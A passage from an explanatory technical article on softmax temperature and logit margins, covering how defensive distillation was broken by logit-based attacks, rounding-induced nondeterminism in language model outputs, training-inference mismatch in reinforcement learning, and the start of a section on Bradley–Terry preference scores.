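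Ngnawé and colleagues call a network with this property margin-consistent. They prove that a cut-off on the margin can perfectly separate vulnerable images from safe ones, whatever perturbation size counts as a threat, if and only if the network is margin-consistent. A Lipschitz constant L does not guarantee this property. If L limits the margin to 10 times the distance to the boundary, an image at a distance of 0.1 can still have a larger margin (0.9) than an image at a distance of 0.2 (0.5).

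Researchers estimated how far 10,000 test images lay from the decision boundary by attacking each image. All the networks tested had been trained to resist attacks. For most of them, ranking the images by margin gave a similar order to ranking them by distance, with correlations of up to 0.86. Two networks had much weaker correlations, and their margins were worse at identifying vulnerable images. These results provide little evidence about ordinary networks, which attackers can fool on nearly every image.

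Yan and Weng (2025), in *RAT*, used the estimated distance to the boundary as a measure of confidence. In an ordinary network, the median distance was more than five times as large for correct predictions as for wrong ones. Standard adversarial training, which uses attacked images, made both medians about three to four times as large. The AUROC for detecting errors barely changed, at 0.825 compared with 0.829 in the ordinary network. Detecting errors depends on how an image's distance compares with those of other images in the same network, whereas resistance to attack depends on the distance itself.

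Their own training method pushes the boundary away from correctly classified images and towards misclassified ones. With this method, distance to the boundary had a higher AUROC than the top probability on CIFAR-10 (0.959 against 0.937) but a lower one on ImageNet (0.847 against 0.868).

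## Defensive distillation: a defence that changed the softmax temperature

In 2015, security researchers proposed defensive distillation, a defense against worst-case perturbations that in effect rescaled the logits. Rescaling logits changes a classifier's confidence but not its decision boundaries. The defense seemed to cut an attack's success rate from 96% to under 1%, but other researchers broke it within a year. This shows that the steepness of softmax at a tie has little to do with how easily an attacker can flip a label.

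### What temperature does to the slope

With two classes and a logit gap of g, softmax at temperature T gives the leading class a probability p = σ(g/T). The slope of p with respect to g is p(1 − p)/T, which equals 1/(4T) when the classes are tied.

| Temperature | Slope at a tie | Probability at a gap of 0.1 | Change in gap that takes the probability from 0.1 to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.025 | 0.5025 | 44 |
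| 1 | 0.25 | 0.525 | 4.4 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 0.731 | 0.44 |
| 0.01 | 25 | 0.99995 | 0.044 |

When T is below 1/4, the slope at a tie exceeds 1, so softmax amplifies, in sense (a), small changes in the gap near the tie. But the probability can only rise from 0 to 1, so a steeper curve rises over a narrower range of gaps. At T = 0.01, the curve is almost flat once the gap is larger than about 0.1.

The estimated distance from an image to the boundary stays the same at every temperature, because T divides both the gap and the rate at which the pixels can change it.

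Some classifiers in ordinary use run at very low temperatures. CLIP models classify a photograph by comparing it with written descriptions, and their logits are similarity scores between −1 and 1 multiplied by a scale learned in training. *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) reports scales from 57 to 92, equivalent to temperatures between 0.011 and 0.018. At these scales, if one of two descriptions scores 0.1 higher in similarity than the other, it receives a probability of at least 0.997. The low temperatures mostly reflect the narrow range of the similarity scores, which could not produce a confident prediction without the scale.

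### Training at a high temperature and running at 1

Distillation is a way to train one network to imitate the probabilities of another, usually larger, network. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, used two networks of the same size:

1. Train the first network with a high softmax temperature T.
2. Record its probabilities for every training image at that temperature. A badly written 7 might get 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1".
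3. Train the second network on these probabilities instead of the labels, again at temperature T.
4. Run the second network at temperature 1.

Defensive distillation was tested with an attack that sets at most 112 pixels to an extreme value, using gradients to choose which ones. The attack targeted each of the nine wrong classes in turn for each of 100 images.

| Training temperature | Attack success, MNIST digits | Attack success, CIFAR-10 photographs |
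|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 96% | 88% |
| 1 | 91% | 93% |
| 5 | 25% | 67% |
| 20 | 1.3% | 18% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 5.1% |

Accuracy on unaltered images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points. Distillation at temperature 1 gave almost no protection, so the apparent benefit came from raising the temperature, not from imitation alone.

Papernot and colleagues explained the result with the Jacobian of softmax. For fixed logits, a higher temperature makes every entry smaller, so the network is less sensitive to its input pixels. They reset the temperature to T = 1 after training on the intuition that the weights would retain this lower sensitivity, but said this needed further formal analysis. Gradients did shrink on CIFAR-10, where the average gradient was below 10^−40 for 8 of the 10,000 test images without distillation and for 7,908 with distillation at T = 100.

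### Why the attack stalled

The logits change with the training temperature T. The training loss depends on the probabilities, which are computed from the logits divided by T, so the network can reach the same probabilities by making its logits T times as large. Carlini and Wagner (2016) measured this on MNIST in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. The absolute values of the logits added up to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and to 482 in one distilled at T = 100.

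Suppose an ordinary network gives an image a logit gap of 5, and the distilled network has learned the same function with logits 100 times as large.

| | Ordinary network, T = 1 | Distilled network, T = 100 | Distilled network, T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap after dividing by T | 5 | 5 | 500 |
| Fastest change in that gap per unit of pixel change | 10 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Distance to the boundary | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
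| Probability of the rival class | 0.0067 | 0.0067 | about 10^−217 |

The last row applies to an attacker who follows the gradient of the training loss. With two classes, the loss is −ln p, and its slope with respect to the gap has size 1 − p, which is the probability of the rival class. The gradient with respect to the pixels is that probability times the rate at which the pixels change the gap. It is 0.067 in the ordinary network and about 10^−214 in the distilled network at T = 1.

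The usual 32-bit number format has no positive number smaller than about 10^−45, so the computer stores this gradient as exactly zero. The same happens with any gap above about 103. The fast gradient sign method then leaves the image unchanged, because zero has no sign. The boundary is still 0.5 away, but the zero gradient gives no information about its direction.

The original results already showed signs of this. The smallest number that the 32-bit format stores at full precision is about 10^−38, so gradients below 10^−40 were at the edge of what the program could represent. The CIFAR-10 network distilled at T = 20 was also extremely confident. Its correct predictions had an average probability of about 0.996, calculated from the accuracy and average confidence that Papernot and colleagues report.

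### Attacks that use the logits

Carlini and Wagner first repaired the existing attack. They divided the distilled network's logits by T before applying softmax, which restored the gradients, and simplified the rule for choosing which pixels to change. The repaired attack succeeded on 96.4% of the digits against the distilled network, changing 36 pixels on average. It succeeded on 86% against an ordinary network, although Carlini and Wagner note that they had tuned the attack for distilled networks.

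A second paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), introduced attacks that avoid softmax altogether. To make the network choose class t, they minimise

max(largest other logit − logit of t, −κ)

together with the size of the perturbation. The slope of a logit gap doesn't vanish when the gap is large, so this objective works at any temperature. The number κ sets how far past the boundary to go. With randomly chosen target classes, these attacks succeeded on every image, with the following average changes:

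| Measure of the change | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels changed | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| Euclidean length | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Largest change to any pixel | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation added almost no value. Their conclusion is fair for the digits, where the correlation between temperature and the size of the change was −0.05 for temperatures from 1 to 100. It slightly understates the CIFAR-10 result, where two of the three measures rose by about 80%, but a change of 0.023 is still only about six of the 255 brightness steps in a digital image.

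They also broke the defense without using the distilled network's gradients. They perturbed digits until an ordinary network misclassified them by a wide margin, then tested them on the distilled network. Nearly all of them fooled it once the wrong class led by 40 on the ordinary network's logits. A lead of 20 was enough to fool a second ordinary network. The distilled network's boundary was therefore close enough to the ordinary network's for the same perturbations to cross it, though the two were not identical.

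A version of the pixel-changing attack that worked from logits also failed against distillation, because it counted a change in a very unlikely class's logit from −100 to −90 as heavily as a change in the leading class's logit. Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, reported that the defense also resisted the fast gradient sign method. Dividing the logits by T didn't restore that attack, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why. This resistance does little to make the defense secure, since an attacker can choose a better method.

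### The same failure without a defense

Ordinary training can saturate softmax just as thoroughly when the task is easy. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained networks to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot. One image had logits of 49.2 for "marked" and −48.6 for "blank". In 32-bit arithmetic, the probabilities came out as exactly 1 and 0, and the gradient was zero. A similar image with logits of 18.5 and −18.1 still had a usable gradient.

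One network still classified 64% of the images correctly under a standard attack that repeats small gradient steps, even when the attack could change every pixel by the full range from black to white. Such an attacker can turn any bubble into any other, so the attack must have failed. When Mahmood and colleagues replaced the loss with the difference between the two logits, accuracy fell to 0% with a change of 4/255 per pixel.

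Some of the apparent robustness was real. A network of the same design, trained only on clearly filled or empty bubbles, resisted both versions of the attack on every image at a perturbation size of 8/255. At 64/255, the standard attack still never succeeded, but the logit version fooled the network on half the images.

For tasks with three or more classes, researchers often use a loss called the difference of logits ratio. It divides the gap between the true class's logit and the largest other logit by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. Multiplying all the logits by 100 leaves this ratio unchanged, so rescaling them does not make the boundary harder to find with this loss.

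### What a softmax probability hides about the logits

Saturation can make the output probabilities misleading, as well as the gradients that attacks follow. In *How the Softmax Output is Misleading*, Ozbulak, De Neve and Van Messem (2018) altered a photograph of an arctic fox until ResNet-50 classified it as a radio, then continued altering it. Three versions had top logits of about 100, 500 and 4,000, and softmax gave all three a probability of 1. The largest logit for any genuine image in the ImageNet validation set was about 52.

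Large logits can also produce low confidence. When the attack raised the logits of two wrong classes together, one image had top logits of about 523 and 522, with the third at 14, but a confidence of only 0.57. That confidence correctly reflects the near-tie between the top two classes, but not their lead of hundreds of units over every other class, including the true one. As the attack continued, more of these images also fooled a second network, while the confidence stayed at about 0.6.

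The same researchers later proposed using the logits to detect such images in *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense* (2019). They set a limit for each class based on the spread of its logits on genuine images, and flagged any image whose logit exceeded it. With a generous limit, the test flagged no genuine images in MNIST, CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. But it can catch only attacks that go far past the boundary, because an attacker who stops just after the label flips doesn't need an unusually large logit.

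### Penalties on large logits

If large logits cause trouble, an obvious response is to keep them small. Logit squeezing adds a penalty for large logits to the training loss. Label smoothing trains the network towards a probability such as 0.9 for the correct class instead of 1, so training no longer pushes the gap between logits ever wider. Papernot and colleagues tried label smoothing on MNIST, and their attack still succeeded 86% of the time.

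Networks that resist attacks do tend to have small logits. Seguin, Ndirango and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks*, found that networks trained on attacked images had smaller top logits and smaller gaps between logits. Within such a network, however, the images with larger gaps were harder to attack. Both can be true because an image's distance to the boundary depends on the size of the gap and on how fast changes to the pixels can change it. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of networks with a built-in limit on that rate, describes an ordinary ResNet-56 whose gap of 10.2 vanished within a distance of 0.07, while a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 was certified safe out to 0.24.

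Shrinking every logit by the same factor would therefore achieve nothing. Seguin and colleagues found that a network could gain some robustness by copying the logits of a robust network, but that small changes to those logits could reduce or remove the benefit. They conclude that a simple penalty is unlikely to be enough.

*Neural Uncertainty Principle* (2026) reports a result more favorable to penalties. It describes a training method whose models resisted standard gradient attacks but had almost no accuracy under attacks using the difference of logits ratio. Adding a logit penalty and a term that rewards consistent predictions on altered images restored much of the accuracy. Because the two were added together, it is unclear how much the penalty contributed.

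### Temperature in training and in use

The 2026 review *Quantum-Enhanced Adversarial Robustness in Artificial Intelligence* no longer considers defensive distillation reliable on its own. Researchers have nevertheless returned to training at a high temperature, without the distillation. In *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax*, Xuan, Yang and Li (2025) trained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 at several temperatures and ran it at T = 1 against attacks that could change each pixel by up to 8/255.

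| Training temperature | Accuracy on unaltered images | Under repeated gradient steps | Under a Carlini–Wagner attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.3% | 0% | 19% |
| 10 | 95.4% | 0.6% | 40% |
| 30 | 95.3% | 91% | 43% |
| 100 | 95.1% | 94% | 37% |

Xuan and colleagues attribute the jump in the third column to features that lie equally far from every wrong class, which leaves the attack with no clear direction. They also argue that attacking at T = 1 keeps the gradients at full strength. But it weakens them when the network was trained at T = 100, the same combination that made the gradients vanish in 2016. Dividing the logits by the training temperature inside the attack would test this, but they don't report doing so.

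The last column is weak evidence of a real gain. On the network trained at T = 1, the Carlini–Wagner attack left 19% of the images correctly classified while the simpler attack left none, so the Carlini–Wagner attack clearly missed perturbations that existed. Xuan and colleagues say that the method does not resist attacks aimed at a chosen class. When they combined it with training on attacked images, accuracy under repeated gradient steps rose from 43% to 49%, but they tried no stronger attack on those networks.

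Training temperature can move the boundary if the network is unable to compensate by enlarging its logits. A fixed Lipschitz constant prevents it from doing so. Let g be the correct class's lead over a single rival, which is negative when the prediction is wrong. The loss is then

ln(1 + e^(−g/T)) ≈ ln 2 − g/(2T) when T is large compared with g

At a low temperature, the loss is almost zero once g is several times T, so training concentrates on images that are still wrong or barely right. At a high temperature, a given increase in g reduces the loss by about the same amount for every image, including those that are already right. The constrained network can increase g only by moving the boundary farther from the image. *Pay attention to your loss* (2021) uses this approximation to show how the temperature controls the trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

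*DP-SGD Without Clipping* (2023) measured the trade-off on CIFAR-10. The networks were also trained to keep their training data private, which lowered their accuracy.

| Training temperature | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified at a radius of 4/255 | Certified at a radius of 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 47.4% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.22 | 44.4% | 24.9% | 0.8% |
| 0.74 | 38.4% | 30.9% | 13.0% |
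| 5.40 | 32.5% | 28.8% | 19.7% |

Vanishing gradients cannot produce these gains, because a certificate is computed from the margin and the Lipschitz constant, not inferred from a failed attack. *Lipschitz Thinking* describes the same pattern, in which higher training temperatures help at larger radii but reduce accuracy on unaltered images.

People also adjust the temperature after training to make a network's confidence match its accuracy. *LiST* (2026) proves, under certain regularity assumptions, that some choice of Lipschitz constant during training makes this adjustment unnecessary. Adjusting the temperature changes the reported probabilities but does not change any label or certified radius.

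## Language models choosing between two nearly tied tokens

A language model can produce different outputs from the same prompt and weights because rounding errors can vary between runs. The errors are tiny, but the model has to pick one token from a vocabulary that often exceeds 100,000. If two tokens are nearly tied, these errors can change which one ranks higher. Each pick becomes part of the input for the next, so the rest of the text may also differ.

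In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters. They gave four models of seven or eight billion parameters the same math and programming problems on 12 hardware configurations, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes (the number of requests processed together). The models used greedy decoding, so in theory every configuration should have produced the same text. The table shows the results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model trained to reason at length, on the 30 competition problems of AIME'24. The BF16 and FP16 number formats use 16 bits per number, and FP32 uses 32.

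| Number format | Standard deviation of accuracy | Standard deviation of answer length | Problems with differing answers | Average position of the first difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 9.15 points | 9,190 tokens | 100% | token 46 |
| FP16 | 5.74 points | 5,990 tokens | 100% | token 430 |
| FP32 | 0 | 0 | 0% | none |

If a coin toss decided whether each of the 30 answers was correct, accuracy would have a standard deviation of about 9.1 points. Switching hardware in BF16 changed this model's score by about as much. The two models without reasoning training varied much less, by under 2 points of accuracy and about 120 to 210 tokens of length, partly because the setup limited them to 2,048 tokens while the reasoning models could write up to 32,768. Even in FP32, the same reasoning model gave differing answers to 5.8% of the 500 problems in MATH500, another math benchmark.

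### How rounding reaches the logits

A computer can store only some numbers exactly, and the gaps between them grow with their size. Just above 1, neighboring BF16 numbers are 0.0078 apart. Suppose a program adds 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1, an example from Yuan and colleagues. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, which is more than half that gap, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. If it adds 0.0016 to 1 first, the result rounds back to 1, and adding 0.0027 leaves it there. A language model adds up billions of products for every token, so there are many places where the order of addition can change the result.

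Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order to the scheduling of parallel threads on the GPU. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 blog post from the AI company Thinking Machines, argues that this explanation is incomplete, because a GPU that repeats the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times gets exactly the same result each time, even though it uses many parallel threads. The post attributes the changing order to the batch size, which is the number of requests the software processes together. The software splits up a sum in whichever way is fastest for that batch size. Since the batch size depends on how busy the server is, a user's output can depend on how many other people are using the model at the same time.

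Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured the resulting errors by running a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on the same text alone and in a batch of 32. They compared the gap between the top two logits at 32,640 positions. The smallest nonzero change in the gap was 0.0625 in BF16 and 0.0078 in FP16, the spacing between adjacent values from 8 to 16 in each format. About half of the gaps did not change, because the error was too small to reach the next value the format can represent. Batching changed the top token at 320 positions in BF16, 45 in FP16 and none in FP32.

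These rates depend heavily on details that few people would think to report, such as text length and batch size. With texts of 512 tokens, a version of the same model showed no batch effect. With 384 tokens, batching altered more than half of the gaps at batch sizes of 8 and 16 but had no effect at 32. A test using only the longer texts would have missed the problem.

Errors can also grow inside the network. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer sends a token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. When experts' scores are nearly tied, a rounding error can change which ones the layer picks, before the model computes its output logits. In *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared two software systems running the same weights. The differences in log-probability had a standard deviation of 0.08 in an ordinary model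 and 0.34 in a mixture-of-experts model, where the largest difference exceeded 10. The two systems chose the same experts in all 24 layers for only 8% of the tokens examined. Even for those tokens the standard deviation was 0.24, so different expert choices for the current token cannot fully explain the mismatch.

### "Know" or "have"

Yuan and colleagues print the probabilities at a point where two BF16 runs on the same question part ways.

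| Token | First run | Second run | Second divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| "know" | 49.75% | 46.64% | 0.94 |
| "have" | 43.91% | 46.65% | 1.06 |
| "need" | 3.18% | 3.39% | 1.07 |
| "'m" | 2.47% | 2.63% | 1.06 |
| "'ve" | 0.49% | 0.52% | 1.06 |

In the first run, the logit of "know" is ln(49.75/43.91), or 0.125, above that of "have". In the second run, the two logits are equal. Neighboring BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are exactly 0.125 apart, so the logit of "know" probably came out one step lower in the second run. This is an inference, since Yuan and colleagues do not give the logits, but it is supported by the probabilities of the remaining four tokens, which all rose by nearly the same factor, as happens under softmax when a single logit falls and the others stay the same.

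The shift is about the size that the two-class theory predicts. When two leading classes hold a combined probability of m, the probability of each changes by about m/4 per unit change in the logit gap. Here m is 0.94, which gives 2.9 percentage points for a gap change of 0.125. "Know" lost 3.1 points and "have" gained 2.7. The rule assumes that one logit rises as much as the other falls, and when only one moves, its token changes slightly more. The total probability that can move is at most tanh(s/4), which is 3.1% for a spread s of 0.125, so this change was almost as large as one rounding step can produce under softmax. The tens of thousands of other tokens in the vocabulary made no practical difference.

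Four steps took the two runs from a rounding error to different answers:

| Step | Change going in | Change coming out |
|---|---|---|
| Layers before the logits | Sums added in a different order | 0.125 in one logit |
| Softmax | 0.125 in one logit | 3.1 percentage points |
| Choice of the top token | 3.1 percentage points | "Have" in place of "know" |
| Repeated generation | One different token | A different text from that point on |

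Softmax is the only step that made the number smaller, and the choice would have flipped even without it. The logits may have been exactly equal in the second run, in which case the program's tie-breaking rule determined the token.

### What softmax does to a rounding error

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, tested whether logit errors are also larger when tokens are nearly tied. They ran questions 50 times alongside varying other requests, using models from four companies and four types of processor. They compared the runs only up to the first differing token, so that the preceding text was always the same. The logits varied by similar amounts whatever the token's probability, but the probabilities varied noticeably in the middle of the range and hardly at all near 0 or 1.

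This separates the effect of softmax from that of the earlier layers about as cleanly as an experiment on real models can. The earlier layers produce an error of roughly constant size, and softmax determines how much that error changes the probabilities. At temperature 1, softmax never magnifies a logit error, so Fu and colleagues' description of it as an amplifier in the middle range is right only in comparison with the ends of the range.

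They also describe the variation as roughly the same for all probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, but this description fits better between 0.2 and 0.8. The slope p(1 − p) is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5, 0.16 at 0.2 and 0.09 at 0.1, so equal logit errors should have nearly three times as much effect at 0.5 as at 0.1 or 0.9.

The studies found different effects of batch size, but they also made different comparisons. Fu and colleagues varied the other requests at each batch size and found more variation in larger batches. Yuan and colleagues varied the GPUs at each batch size and found less variation in larger batches. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty compared each batch with a request processed alone and found almost no difference between batches of 2 and 64.

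### A map of a near-tie

Rounding breaks the boundary between two tied classes into fragments, whereas a smooth function would have a smooth boundary. In *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) took the prompt "The capital of France is" and adjusted its numerical representation inside Llama-3.1-8B until the top two tokens were nearly tied. They then moved the representation across a fine grid in each of three planes, in steps of 10^−10, and recorded which token ranked first at each point.

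Between 15.4% and 16.3% of neighboring cell pairs disagreed, and each plane contained roughly 800 separate regions. A single straight boundary across the same grid would separate at most about 0.5% of neighboring pairs. The model ran in FP32, so greater precision makes the fragmented zone much narrower but still leaves it fragmented.

The cause lies in the layers before the logits. Islam and colleagues found that rounding erases most tiny changes to the input, leaving the model's final internal state unchanged, while a few make it jump. The average gain of these jumps, meaning the change in the state divided by the change in the input, was in the hundreds of thousands or millions. This is mainly because the input changes were so small, since the state itself moved by at most about 0.015 in these tests. A jump this small can change the chosen token only if the top two are already almost tied,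 and the researchers had arranged the tie here. The map therefore doesn't show how often a model gets into a near-tie.

### From one token to a different answer

Flips between nearly tied tokens are uncommon. *MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) compared batched BF16 runs of five models with a reference that always added numbers in the same order. Before the texts diverged, the top token differed at 0.3% to 1.3% of positions. In four of the models, the rival token was always among the top three. In the fifth, the reasoning model from Yuan and colleagues' table, about 10% of the flips involved a token outside the top 50, which a near-tie between two tokens can't explain.

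Yuan and colleagues suggest that small errors accumulate as the text gets longer. Chu and colleagues found no such build-up in the model's cache, which stores intermediate results for each earlier token. The cache's distance from the reference stayed small and constant until the model first chose a different token, then jumped by a factor of at least 12. Longer answers diverge more often because they contain more near-ties, even if the errors don't grow.

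The reasoning model flipped at 1.16% of positions on MATH500. If each position independently had that chance of flipping, the first flip would come after 86 tokens on average, and almost no answer would reach 1,000 tokens without one. Yuan and colleagues observed the first difference after an average of 65 tokens on the same benchmark. They compared 12 runs, any of which could be the first to differ, so an earlier split is expected.

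Chu and colleagues then tested how much a single flip affects the rest of an answer. Wherever the batched run was about to choose a different token, they substituted the reference token and its cache entry. About one to two and a half of these repairs per answer were enough to make the whole text match the reference. Nearly all the differences between two long answers therefore come from a few tokens, and the later differences arise because the model is continuing a different text.

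The Thinking Machines post describes a test on a much larger model, Qwen3-235B. The researchers sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers, each 1,000 tokens long. All the answers shared the first 102 tokens, which ended with Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 answers gave the birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Later near-ties must have split the larger group again, since the most common answer appeared only 78 times.

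As this example suggests, a flip can be harmless. Yuan and colleagues point out that replacing "the" with "that" does not necessarily turn a correct answer into a wrong one, and they found no clear link between the size of the probability errors and the variation in accuracy.

### What it costs to remove the flips

There are several ways to prevent flips or make them rarer, and each acts on a different step:

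- *More precision.* Running everything in FP32 removes almost all flips but takes about twice as much memory and time. Yuan and colleagues store the weights in BF16 and calculate in FP32, which uses 34% less memory than full FP32 and kept differing answers below 3.4%.
- *A fixed order of addition.* With software that adds numbers in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 Feynman answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the best version took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26.
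- *Checking the near-ties.* Chu and colleagues recalculate a token only when the gap between the top two logits is small. Two of their models gave fully reproducible answers after rechecking 15% and 19% of tokens. The reasoning model needed checks on half of its tokens.
- *Training for wider gaps.* Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty added a penalty for small gaps to the training of a small model. Flips fell from 197 to 128, but accuracy on school math problems fell from 35.9% to 33.1%.

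The last result shows that changing the model alone has limits. Training made near-ties rarer but did not shrink the rounding errors, so the remaining flips happened at the same median gap as before, 0.125.

### Greedy choice compared with sampling

With sampling, a small change in probabilities near a tie only slightly changes how often each token is chosen. In the "know" and "have" example, greedy decoding chose "know" in one run and "have" in the other. Sampling at temperature 1 would have chosen "know" 49.75% of the time under the first set of probabilities and 46.64% under the second. At a temperature of 0.7, which Yuan and colleagues used for their sampling tests, the difference would be about 4.5 percentage points.

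Even when the program reuses the same random numbers, sampled text is little or no easier to reproduce than greedily decoded text. Suppose two tokens compete and rounding changes their logit gap g by δ. Greedy decoding changes its choice only if g is within δ of zero, whereas sampling can change its choice at any gap, with a probability of about σ(g + δ) − σ(g). Integrated over all gaps, this probability equals exactly δ, the same total as for greedy decoding. Softmax therefore spreads the sensitivity over a wider range of gaps without reducing the total.

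The two methods would therefore diverge equally often if all gaps were equally common. In Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's data, small gaps were somewhat more common than large ones, which gives sampling a slight advantage. Sampling helps mainly in the average over many answers. A shift of 3 points at a near-tie hardly changes how often the model takes each route, even if it changes which route a particular run takes.

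Yuan and colleagues' results fit this reading. They sampled 16 answers to each AIME problem and compared the average accuracy across six hardware configurations. For the reasoning model in BF16, the standard deviation was 1.7 points, compared with 9.15 for greedy decoding. They see this as evidence that low precision adds variance to sampled results. But the average accuracy of 480 fresh random answers would have a standard deviation of up to 2.3 points by chance alone, so rounding may only have changed which answers were drawn. With 64 answers per problem, the standard deviation in BF16 was 0.37 points, lower than the 0.74 in FP32. Averaging sampled answers therefore gives a more dependable score than a single greedy run in BF16, and Yuan and colleagues also recommend it.

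Fu and colleagues expect rounding to substantially affect text generated at temperatures above zero, because it shifts the mid-range probabilities, but they didn't measure such text. These shifts change the odds of choices that the program was already making at random.

### When the generating and training programs disagree

Rounding matters differently when a model learns from its own output. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a program scores them, and training raises the probability of the tokens in good answers. To save time, developers usually generate the answers with an inference engine and update the weights with a separate training engine. Both engines use the same weights, but they add numbers in different orders, so rounding leads them to compute slightly different probabilities for each token.

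*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example from the model Qwen3-8B. The inference engine continued "The problem states" with "that", while the training engine assigned its highest probability, 0.56, to a colon and two line breaks. This left a probability of at most 0.44 for "that" in the training engine, so the logit gap between the two continuations must have differed by at least about 0.25 between the engines.

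To find out whether such differences matter, the researchers built an inference engine that matches the training engine exactly. They trained a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters using the ordinary inference engine and again using the matching one, with no other difference between the runs. With the ordinary engine, the score on held-out problems rose to 0.29, then fell to 0.07 after step 280. With the matching engine, the score kept rising and reached 0.53. Thinking Machines saw a similar collapse in its own experiment and avoided it either by making the engines match or by correcting for the mismatch.

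### Why rare tokens have the largest log-probability errors

Training uses the logarithm of each token's probability, which is most sensitive to changes in the token's own logit when the token is unlikely. Dividing the slope of p, p(1 − p), by p gives the slope of ln p with respect to that logit, which is 1 − p. Without the factor of p, the slope no longer shrinks toward zero as the token becomes less likely. The table shows the effect of raising a token's logit by 0.125, the same rounding step as before.

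| Probability before | Probability after | Rise (percentage points) | Rise in ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.9991 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 0.9 | 0.911 | 1.1 | 0.012 |
| 0.5 | 0.531 | 3.1 | 0.061 |
| 0.1 | 0.112 | 1.2 | 0.112 |
| 0.001 | 0.00113 | 0.01 | 0.125 |

In percentage points, a small perturbation changes the probability most at a near-tie and hardly at all in the first and last rows. On the logarithmic scale, the probability changes most in the last row, by more than a thousand times as much as in the first.

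*Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) derives the corresponding limit for errors in all the logits. If no logit is off by more than ε, the error in ln p is at most about 2ε(1 − p) when ε is small. The token's own logit can contribute up to (1 − p)ε, and the logits of the other tokens, whose probabilities sum to 1 − p, can together contribute up to the same amount.

They add that the errors on sampled tokens are biased. Suppose that rounding is equally likely to raise or lower a rare token's logit by 0.125. The inference engine draws the token more often when the error has raised its probability, so about 56% of the draws come from overestimates. The average error in ln p over these draws is then about 0.016 rather than zero. These errors add up along an answer, so with a hundred such tokens, the inference engine would assign the whole answer nearly five times the probability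 that the training engine does.

Yu and colleagues have an exact version of the 1 − p rule. Let k be the training engine's probability for a token divided by the inference engine's, p the training engine's probability, and ε the difference between the two engines' log-odds. Then

k − 1 = (1 − p)(e^ε − 1)

They measured both parts on about 12 million tokens from a mixture-of-experts model. The typical size of ε varied by a factor of only 1.8 between unlikely and nearly certain tokens, while the typical size of ln k varied by a factor of more than 300,000. The engines therefore disagree by about the same amount in log-odds whether a token is unlikely or nearly certain, and softmax accounts for most of the difference between the two groups. This agrees with what Fu and colleagues found by comparing logits with probabilities.

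The standard correction multiplies each token's contribution to training by k. Occasional huge values of k make training unstable, so developers often cap k. Tokens reach a fixed cap at different gaps in log-odds. With a cap of 2, a token with a probability of 0.9 reaches it when the log-odds differ by 2.4, while a token with a probability of 0.01 reaches it at 0.7. Yu and colleagues instead use a cap of 1 + λ(1 − p), where p is the token's probability and λ is a constant, so that every token reaches the cap at the same difference in log-odds. On three mixture-of-experts models, this gave the highest average score on five math benchmarks among the methods they compared.

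Li and colleagues address this by excluding from training any token less than about two millionths as probable as the top one, and they report that training becomes more stable. The 1 − p rule doesn't explain why the threshold should be so low, because 1 − p is already 0.99 for a token with a probability of 0.01 and can hardly rise further. If the rarest tokens do particular harm, there must be another reason, such as larger logit errors or the sampling bias.

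When a token is nearly certain, 1 − p is so small that Yu and colleagues' cap falls within the rounding error of the stored log-probabilities. The cap then cuts off rounding noise instead of real disagreements. In one test, average accuracy was 29.0% with this cap and 34.8% when the researchers stopped it from tightening further for tokens with probabilities above 0.995.

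## Preference models: where near-certain probabilities are the sensitive ones

A given change in a logit changes the probability most when the probability is near 50%. When a probability is converted back into a logit, a given change in the probability has the largest effect if the outcome is nearly certain. Developers who train language models on human preferences work in both directions, first fitting scores to people's choices between some responses and then using those scores to predict choices between others.

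### Scores from comparisons

Developers show people two responses to the same prompt and record which one they prefer. The standard statistical description of these choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each response a score and sets the probability that people prefer i to j at

p_ij = σ(s_i − s_j)

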